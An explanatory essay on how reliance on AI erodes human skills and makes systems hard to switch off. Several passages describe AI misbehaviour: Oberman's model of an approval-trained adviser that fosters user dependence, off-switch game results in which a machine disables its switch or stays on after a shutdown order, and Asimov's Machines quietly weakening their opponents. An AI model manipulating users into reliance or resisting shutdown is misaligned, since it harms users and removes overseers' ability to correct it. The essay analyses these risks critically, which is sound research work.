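A hospital can run out of skilled people even if no doctor forgets anything, because the next generation may never learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how AI affects learning in 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

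The developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, and the others 67 per cent. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check a machine's work. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided developers learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

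How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. In three, developers asked for explanations or tried to understand the code, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, they left most of the work or the debugging to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked more questions may have been better learners anyway.

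Other experiments have found both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports on trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's work at the time but lowered their later unaided scores by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 people a supervised test without AI and found that those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student up to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was greatest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

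So AI can help people learn as well as spare them from learning. The outcome probably depends partly on whether an employer or a school rewards people for understanding the work or only for finishing it. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were told to work as fast as they could.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered how much skill a sensible organisation would keep. In their model, staff look for one kind of error with an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation can maintain their skill by training them or by having them do some of the work by hand, which is slower. Without either, they lose part of that skill in every period.

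The chance of catching an error depends on all the evidence that people and the checker have between them:

detection = Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645)

B stands for what people without special training would notice, and equals 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example. K is the skill the organisation maintains, and C is the evidence from the checker, which drops to zero when the checker fails. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so each extra piece of evidence raises detection by less than the one before. The value 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent.

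Suppose the organisation raises its staff's skill from 1 to 2. The benefit depends on the checker:

| Checker | Detection with skill of 1 | Detection with skill of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (C = 0) | 30% | 44% |
| Weak (C = 2.25) | 59% | 68% |
| Strong (C = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The same training helps people catch 14 more errors in every hundred when there is no checker, but only one more in about 570 when there is a strong one. An organisation with a strong checker therefore gains almost nothing from paying for the training while the checker is working. The training could still help when the checker fails, but that alone may not justify the expense.

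Gan and Gan then calculated what an organisation would do to minimise its total costs, including all the harm from errors it missed. They simulated a long period in which the checker worked, followed by a failure.

| Checker | Skill kept | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
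| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops practising by hand. When the checker fails, its staff miss 78.5 per cent of errors, close to the 87.4 per cent that people without the training would miss. Because the organisation starts rebuilding skills immediately, the gap between the best and worst checkers shrinks from more than 53 percentage points to about 6 after ten periods.

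The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the damage, yet still lets it happen, so complacency isn't the cause. Counting both normal running and failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the one with the worst misses 15 per cent. During failures alone, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the one with the worst. A manager who cares about the long-run average should therefore buy the better checker and cut the practice. But that could be a terrible decision if one missed error during a failure can do damage that years of good results won't make up for.

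The organisation keeps even less skill if others bear part of the harm from its mistakes. If it bears only 30 per cent of the harm and has the intermediate checker, it catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 per cent.

In this example, if a regulator required every organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors without its checker, costs with the best checker would rise by only about 15 per cent. They would still be a third lower than with the intermediate checker. Staff could also catch more errors during a failure by accepting more false alarms. If they allowed 20 per cent instead of 5, the organisation with the best checker would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of a failure, instead of 21.5 per cent.

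These results come from a simulation, and their size depends on numbers that Gan and Gan chose. Their direction depends on the assumption that human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by producing a more detailed picture that only an expert can interpret, and an organisation using one might train its people more.

The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. At the hypothetical hospital, one doctor only suspects that the system is missing a type of tumour, so the recovery shown in the table would not begin until somebody confirmed the fault.

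### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

An organisation might plan to train people only when it needs them. Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic why this leaves a gap. Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1 to meet a safety standard, they lose 10 per cent of their skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before any help arrives. To stay at or above 1 for all four periods, they have to start with

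1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

or 37 per cent more than the standard requires. More generally, if q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect, the organisation has to start with at least

required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

If training took ten periods, the staff would need to start with about 2.6 times the required skill. This is a serious problem for professions like radiology, where training takes years. Even a generous training programme, announced on the day the hospital lost confidence in its system, would not help the patients scanned that month.

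Trainees who are close to finishing count towards the reserve. The organisation also needs a smaller reserve if staff regain skill by doing the work during the failure, or if outside experts can come quickly. If decisions can safely wait until the checker is working again, the organisation may need no human reserve.

### An adviser that gains influence

People can become dependent on a machine even if their skills stay the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes an AI system that seems safe because it can only give advice, which the user is always free to ignore. But someone who asks for driving directions and finds that they are usually right may stop checking them and, a year later, follow every turn without knowing the route.

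Let ε be the share of the user's actions that follow the advice. After each message, it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The developer rewards the system for the user's approval. A straightforward, helpful answer gets the most approval right away. A message that flatters the user or encourages dependence gets slightly less, but users who already rely on the system rate its later answers more highly. The system therefore gives up some approval now for more later.

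In Oberman's example, encouraging dependence costs 0.1 units of approval and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units to every later round. Each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. If a conversation lasts 15 rounds, an encouraging message in the first round earns back

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

and isn't worth sending. With a sixteenth round the total reaches 0.102, and sending it pays. If the relationship has no fixed end and reliance never fades, the most rewarding policy is to send such messages for 64 rounds. By then, the user follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

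A developer who tests the system in short conversations would see nothing wrong, because the same system with the same reward behaves differently in longer ones. Checking each message for harm would not help much either, because a message can build reliance even when it recommends what the user already planned to do.

Oberman considers two safeguards. A fixed limit on the system's influence would restrict how much control the user could lose from then on, but might leave the system with an incentive to increase its influence up to that limit. Erasing its memory every 15 rounds would remove the incentive in this example, but would not help a user who trusts the system completely from the start. Neither safeguard would undo the effects of advice the user had already followed, and both would make the system less useful.

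The example shows that rewarding approval can produce dependence, but it doesn't show that companies' systems work this way. Oberman cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed real conversations and found measurable deference to AI. But people could defer for many reasons, including that the advice is often good. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own.

Oberman's system differs from the hospital's because its training gives it an incentive to increase reliance. In Gan and Gan's model, the checker only gets better, and the organisation responds by relying on it more. Oberman leaves out the loss of unaided skill, which could make matters worse because a user who finally decided to ignore the advice would be less able to manage without it.

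### Practice rules and simulators

Some industries already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, as Gan and Gan report. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise certain emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

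These rules show that a society can choose to pay to maintain skills it seldom uses. But it is easier to count hours or landings than to test whether people could cope in an emergency. If Casner and colleagues are right, pilots mainly lose the ability to diagnose faults and decide what to do, and three uneventful landings would give them little practice at either. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency would have difficulty determining how often they did.

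After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most rules on practice would require, yet their detection rate fell. Either the fall had little to do with lost skill, or frequent practice isn't enough to keep people attentive when they know they will soon have the machine's help again.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or using simulators if managers found that idea laughable. A very basic simulator can teach people how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught certain medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. So people may be able to keep a skill without doing all the old work.

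Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems as well as the right response to each known fault. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

Gan and Gan would set the amount of practice by testing what people can do. An organisation could plant known errors in its work, switch off the checker, and count the errors staff find and the false alarms they raise. The test would need to be large, because with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, the margin of error would be too wide to detect the skill that staff in the example lose in a single period. Managers could lose a good part of their reserve before a small annual test detected any loss.

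### Skills that nobody needs to keep

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, and teaching them would serve little purpose. Unaided practice takes radiologists' time away from patients, so the hospital should have a reason for each skill it tries to preserve.

*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) offers an economic model in which AI reduces the value of some levels of skill more than others. Basic knowledge stays valuable because people need it to use and oversee AI, as does advanced expertise, which people need to design and supervise complex systems. Workers gain little from acquiring a range of ability between the two, which AI replaces directly.

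People usually develop advanced skills by first practising intermediate ones. A junior radiologist becomes a senior one by reading thousands of ordinary scans. If a hospital gives all of those scans to a machine, it will need another way to train the experts who supervise the machine. Intermediate skills may then be worth teaching even if nobody would pay for them on their own.

Whether a skill is worth keeping also depends on what else could do the job. If the hospital could send its scans to a second system that makes different mistakes, or wait a day for repairs, its radiologists might not need to stay in practice. The case for keeping a skill is strongest when the work can't wait and every available machine is likely to fail in the same way.

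### From individuals to societies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned about what he calls enfeeblement. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the word for people coming to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves, and count it among the risks that could affect whole societies. There is good evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI and that some learn less when it does their work for them. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is more mixed. All of this evidence comes from studies of particular tasks. The studies lasted between a few minutes and a few years, and none measured whether a country could manage without AI.

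A society can lose a skill that no individual has lost, so averaging the results wouldn't settle that question. Suppose every radiologist stays fully skilled until retirement, but medical schools stop teaching people to read scans. If careers last 40 years and retirements are evenly spread, half of the radiologists will have retired in 20 years. However reassuring the Norwegian trial is about the doctors in it, it has no bearing on this kind of loss. A society can also keep a skill that most of its members have lost. Most people in rich countries couldn't grow enough food to live on, but this does little harm because farmers can.

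To find out whether a country still has a fallback in radiology, somebody would have to count the people who can read scans unaided, test them, and check that enough students are learning from them. Somebody would also have to find out how many hospitals use the same system, since hospitals can't take one another's patients if their systems all fail together.

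## What makes a system hard to switch off

A natural objection to the argument from dependence is that people can always unplug a machine. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with this remark. The objection is correct for most machines, including the hospital's cancer system, in the limited sense that they can't stop anyone from unplugging them.

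To switch off a machine at the right moment, someone must have the legal authority and physical means to stop it, be willing to do so, and judge correctly whether stopping it would do more good than harm. The hospital's board still has the authority and the means. But it is unwilling to use them with only two radiologists left, and it can't judge whether the doctor who suspects a fault is right. Better shutdown controls or more legal power for the board would not help with either problem.

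### The cost of stopping

Stopping a system is worthwhile when

p × H > C

People should stop the system if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the system will cause harm if it keeps running, H is the size of that harm, and C is the loss caused by the interruption. This means they should stop it if p is greater than C ÷ H.

Suppose a hypothetical company runs a service worth $10 million a day and would need ten days to replace the system behind it. The company fears a fault that could do $500 million of harm. If a fallback can cover a share f of the service during those ten days, stopping costs

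C = $10 million × 10 × (1 − f)

If a fallback covers 80 per cent of the service, stopping the system costs $20 million and is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 4 per cent. If the fallback covers only 10 per cent, stopping costs $90 million and the threshold rises to 18 per cent. So even with the same system, fault and switch, a company facing a 10 per cent chance of harm should stop in the first case and carry on in the second.

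The threshold also depends on who pays and on how much harm the company can still prevent:

| Situation | Threshold with 80% cover | Threshold with 10% cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping prevents all the harm, and the company would bear all of it | 4% | 18% |
| Stopping comes late and prevents only half the harm | 8% | 36% |
| The company would bear only 30 per cent of the harm | 13% | 60% |
| The company also loses 4 per cent of its business for a year | 33% | 47% |

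A manager may be unwilling to stop a system even when the expected harm clearly outweighs the cost of stopping it. If a manager always stops a system at a 4 per cent chance of harm, 24 out of 25 shutdowns will prove unnecessary. Everyone can see that each shutdown costs $20 million, but nobody can point to the disaster that one of them prevented, so a manager who orders two or three may well be dismissed.

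The formula is less useful when the harm is too large for anyone to recover from. A company can treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $500 million as a $5 million expense, because it will face many such risks and the losses will average out. A society can't average out a disaster that ends it, so it should stop at a lower chance of harm than the formula gives.

Competition explains the last row of the table. Customers who leave during the ten days may not come back, and 4 per cent of the company's business for a year is worth $146 million. Most of that isn't a loss to society, because the customers get the same service from somebody else. Competitors can even be the fallback. If they could take on most of the company's customers for ten days, it would make sense for society to stop the system at a much lower chance of harm than the company would accept on its own.

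Rival companies can't cover for one another if they all rent their systems from the same supplier. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If ten companies use the same faulty model, stopping it would cause ten times as much disruption as it would for one company, but the fault would also do ten times as much harm, so size alone doesn't change the threshold for stopping it. The threshold rises because the other companies can't fill in, and a fallback that would have carried 80 per cent of the service may carry only 10 per cent.

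### A shutdown that nobody chose

An outage gives some idea of how much harm it would do to stop a system deliberately without preparation. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the payment app Venmo, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website, among many others.

According to Amazon, the fault began in a program that automatically updated the internet addresses of a database service for a group of data centres in Virginia. Two copies of the program were running at the same time. One was delayed and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as part of a routine clean-up. This left no addresses, so other systems could not find the database. The program could not repair the damage, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

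That took them a little under three hours. But Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers relied on the database, and by the time the database came back, so much work had piled up that the system kept falling further behind. Engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of the system, and they needed about eleven more hours to get it fully working. The ten days in the hypothetical company's calculation should therefore include restart time.

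Many people who lost a service that day had never chosen to rely on Amazon and probably didn't know they did. Amazon has data centres in dozens of regions, but customers who hadn't paid to run their services in more than one had no fallback ready. The outage is evidence that dependence is widespread, but since most services were back within a day, it isn't evidence that dependence is disastrous.

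Amazon then switched off the program that had caused the fault, in every region of the world, until engineers could fix it. It could take this step, which the hospital's board can't bring itself to take, presumably because its staff had other ways of managing the addresses.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI had the right to withdraw GPT-4o, a model that people used through its chatbot ChatGPT, and could do so for all of them at once. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It soon made the model a default option for paying customers again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

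*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts that people wrote during the protest. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One user, who had treated the model as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss a huge blow. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they help to explain why people objected but can't show how many of ChatGPT's users depended on the model.

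Newer models were available the whole time, and OpenAI considered GPT-5 better. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts from a longer period and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one effectively for its users. Some users had spent months learning how to get what they wanted from GPT-4o, and much of what they learned was useless with GPT-5.

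GPT-4o also had known faults. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which studied reactions in Japanese and English, suggests that users' emotional attachment makes a model harder to withdraw, so companies may keep older models running despite their weaknesses. If so, a system that gains approval by encouraging reliance, like the one in Oberman's model, would also become harder to switch off.

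OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement 15 days in advance, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that the company had changed the personality of later models in response to the complaints. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. Most users had moved to something else in the six months since the first attempt.

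OpenAI had complete control over GPT-4o, yet it reversed the model's shutdown within days, under mostly commercial pressure, and could carry it through only when few people still needed the model. The company was replacing one product with another, and nobody had warned it that GPT-4o was about to cause a disaster. With such a warning, it might have ignored the protests.

### Removing Chinese models

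The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a similar warning about a much larger group of users. Its joint report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published on 20 November 2026, examined American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models because their developers publish the weights. The committees' Republican chairmen warned that once such technology is embedded, removing it takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars.

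In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications manufacturers, was a threat to American networks. Some carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to set aside about $5 billion to replace it.

American companies are choosing Chinese models for much the same reasons. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, OpenRouter sent 60 per cent of its American traffic to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

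The comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates the difficulty for many of these companies. Replacing a carrier's equipment means sending people up masts all over the country, but a company that reaches a model through OpenRouter can switch to another by changing a setting and testing the results. Switching is harder for a company that has built a product on a Chinese model. The coding company Cursor developed its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. To replace Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to repeat at least some of its training on a different model.

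Nobody can switch off an open-weight model for everyone. A company that runs its own copy on its own computers can carry on even if Moonshot goes bankrupt or is told by the Chinese government to cut off foreign customers. But if somebody found a dangerous fault in the model, neither Moonshot nor the American government could stop every copy. They couldn't even list the copies, since the committees found that much of the use is hard to track.

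Uren considers the report vague about what the security risks are. In the rule for stopping, the companies have a good estimate of C but almost no estimate of p or H. A manager weighing an unspecified danger against a bill up to thirty times as high will probably keep the Chinese model. The committees recommend helping to build an American open-weight alternative, which would lower C whatever the risk turns out to be.

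### When a person should have the last word

A person who is able and willing to stop a machine can still make the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model called the off-switch game to study when a machine should still leave the decision to a person.

In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the person. The person knows whether the action is good, but the robot isn't certain. Switching off is worth zero to both of them.

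If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Waiting helps even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good, since the person might still prevent a mistake. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the person might decide wrongly, it has a reason to disable the switch.

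Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If a person who is always right decides, the bad cases disappear and the value rises to 8. Now suppose the person is right with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gets the 10 only if the person correctly allows a good action, and loses the 20 only if the person wrongly allows a bad one:

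0.8 × p × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − p) × 20 = 12p − 4

This is more than 4 only if p is greater than two thirds. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time raises the value to 6.8, but one who tosses a coin lowers it to 2.

The same sum applies to a hospital that has to decide whether doctors may overrule its cancer system, even though the system itself has no say in the matter. The answer changes as the system improves. If q is the probability that the action is good, the person has to be right more often than

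10q ÷ (10q + 20(1 − q))

| Chance that the machine's action is good | How often the person has to be right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |

As the system gets better, a doctor who overrules it can go from improving the results to making them worse, even if her judgment is as good as it was ten years ago. This happens sooner if her skill has declined for lack of practice. An administrator who looked only at average results would then have a good reason to take away her power to overrule the system.

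But the calculation relies on the machine's own estimate of how often it is right. If its actions are good only half the time, instead of 80 per cent, acting at once is worth −5, while letting a person who is right 60 per cent of the time decide is worth −1. Under the original estimate, that person should have had no say. People may therefore want to keep the final decision even when the calculation favours letting the machine act, in case the calculation is wrong.

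### Objections to the off-switch game

The game assumes that people make mistakes at random or not at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found that a robot should still wait if it is unsure enough and the person is reliable enough. Their example of someone too unreliable is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions as usually unrealistic, and so extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

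Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little error it can take. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If he asks and Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, the average is

40.5 − 41e

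Rob should ask only if e is less than about 1.2 per cent, and people mishear each other, change their minds and lie about what they want more often than that. Rob may be right not to ask someone so unreliable, but Neth argues that this depends on whether Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are sensible. The game was supposed to keep people safe without requiring programmers to describe human preferences correctly in advance, but getting those beliefs right would be just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already made the related point that a machine can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if programmers make a mistake in how it represents what people want.

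The person in the original game also knows everything relevant, which is the assumption that opacity undermines most directly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a machine that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the machine knows which of the two its code will work on. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

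| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks permission, the person can't tell which code it has. The person's best policy is then to say yes on a new system and no on an old one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the machine asks only about code for the new system and runs the other kind without asking, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

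The person in this example never makes a mistake, and the machine's only goal is to help. Even so, the machine sometimes does best by acting without asking, because the person lacks some of the information it has. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make it best for the machine to ask less often. An organisation therefore can't assume that a better display or a fuller report will give people more control.

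Another unrealistic assumption is that the person decides only once and that being asked is no burden. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a game of 100 rounds in which a person rejects the machine's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The machine may do better by staying on, since it has 99 more rounds to find something the person would like. The problem disappears if the person can also say "wait", because an order to shut down then means nothing is worth waiting for. They also point out that an assistant would be useless if it asked permission before picking up each mug. They think machines in games like these would mostly fail in fairly safe ways, by pausing or asking again, and that people may have to settle for less than perfect obedience.

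Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves identified a further limit. If the machine can learn what people want from another source, it may do best to disable its off switch, collect the information, and then decide for itself.

A designer could avoid much of this by making obedience a rule that the machine never weighs against anything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a machine with five goals in strict order. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch available rank above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a breach of either. The paper proves that the design works in a single round of the game Garber and colleagues described, and gives a limit on how often it would fail over many rounds.

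A machine that obeys every command to stop would also obey people when they are wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions of this kind make machines perform much worse, and that researchers need much better evidence that dangerous machines would resist shutdown before accepting that loss. The argument from dependence doesn't rely on that evidence, because it also applies to machines that always stop when told to.

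### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse what the system produces, and to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many of those used to screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or help run the electricity supply.

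These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

The article secures the physical means of stopping a system, and the Act also requires organisations to give the people who oversee it enough training and authority. It goes some way towards good judgement too, since those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. But it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much evidence would justify a shutdown, or to rehearse one. Nor does it require a fallback that could carry on the work. (Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one way of making a system robust.)

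If the article applied to the hypothetical hospital, a stop button and two trained radiologists might satisfy it. The phrase "a safe state" fits a machine such as a robot arm, which does no harm once it stops moving. A hospital that stops reading scans is not in a safe state, because patients with cancer go untreated.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and insurers to have an exit plan for every outside computing service that supports an important function. They must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business, and they must test the plan. Lawmakers could extend the same duty to hospitals and power companies that rely on AI. This would be more expensive than a stop button, but it would make switching a system off less disruptive.

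### Fallbacks and shutdown drills

The rule for stopping also gives a rough idea of how much a fallback is worth. If the hypothetical company faces a 10 per cent chance of the $500 million fault and its fallback covers only 10 per cent of the service, it is cheaper to keep running and accept an expected loss of $50 million. With 80 per cent cover, it can stop for $20 million, so the better fallback is worth $30 million in that one emergency.

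The company can't know that its fallback covers 80 per cent until it has tested it. Running the service on the fallback for a day as a drill would cost about $2 million, or $8 million a year for quarterly drills. Excluding the cost of maintaining the fallback, the drills would pay for themselves if they changed the outcome of one such emergency every three or four years.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. If the company held one every month for a year and all twelve went well, the chance of failure at each attempt could still be as high as 22 per cent, because a fallback that unreliable would pass twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries:

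0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Like a simulator, a drill tests only failures that somebody has thought of. Facebook regularly took whole data centres offline to practise recovering from their loss. In October 2021, a faulty command during routine maintenance cut off all of its data centres at once. The tools engineers would normally have used to fix the problem also stopped working, and the company's own security slowed down staff who went to the data centres in person. Facebook was offline for about six hours. Its engineers wrote afterwards that the earlier drills had helped them bring the service back without overloading it, but that they had never practised losing the whole network.

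A useful shutdown drill has to remove everything that would disappear in a real shutdown, including the supplier's other services and any tools that run on the same model. The organisation should measure how much of the work the fallback covers and how long it takes to start the fallback and to switch back. It should agree beforehand on what evidence would justify a real shutdown and who can order one, so that staff don't have to work this out while losses mount, as Knight Capital's did.

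The hospital could start by turning the system off one morning a month for fifty of the day's four hundred scans. Its two radiologists would read those scans with help from a few others hired from elsewhere. Afterwards, the hospital could run the same fifty scans through the system and compare the results. It would learn how many scans its staff can read in a morning and how many extra people it would need in an emergency. It would also start to build a record of who has cancer that is independent of the system, which it has lacked for years. After enough mornings, that record might settle whether the doctor is right.

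## Drift into dependence compared with a robot revolt

Stories about losing control of machines usually involve a revolt. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, described how it could happen without one. The passage became widely known because the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). Joy recalls finding it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which identified the author only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and one gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, also a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning in the passage and felt he had to confront it.

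Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and that either people let the machines make all the decisions or some people keep control of them. He thinks the first could happen without people voluntarily handing over power or the machines seizing it. As society grew more complex, people would let machines make more of their decisions because the results were better. Eventually nobody would be able to make the decisions that kept everything running, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

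That is true only if people have to switch everything off at once, as in Samuel Butler's story of machines that suddenly vanish. A society that wanted to regain its independence could replace the easiest systems first and take decades over the rest. It would be unable to do this only if the systems depended on one another so closely that none could be switched off alone, or if people no longer knew enough to build substitutes. Kaczynski offers no evidence for either condition.

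If people do keep control of the machines, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to run the large systems and everyone else to become superfluous. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a kind one might keep them as comfortable as domestic animals. In this scenario, someone competent can still switch the machines off, but most people have no say in when that happens.

Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is little comfort if Kaczynski is right, because getting used to each change is how people drift into dependence. But Joy himself worried mostly about robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves, and about the small groups who might release them.

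### Revolt and dependence in fiction

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and kill every human being except one. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), the danger comes from a breakdown rather than a revolt. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. The Machine and the equipment that repairs it both start to fail, and nobody knows enough to do the repairs. The people underground die, but others are living on the surface without the Machine.

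In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines manage the world's economy, and nobody can follow their calculations. They begin to make small errors that harm people who oppose them. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are weakening anyone who might get rid of them. The world is peaceful and prosperous, and Calvin doubts that people ever controlled their own future.

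Revolt and dependence overlap even in these stories. By the time Čapek's robots attack, people have stopped working and having children. Asimov's Machines use no violence, but they secretly undermine human control, so his story is closer to a takeover than to a drift into dependence.

### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The loss is active if the systems themselves behave in ways that undermine human control. It is passive if people lose control by relying on AI too much for decisions or other important functions of society. (Companies and governments define the term in other ways.)

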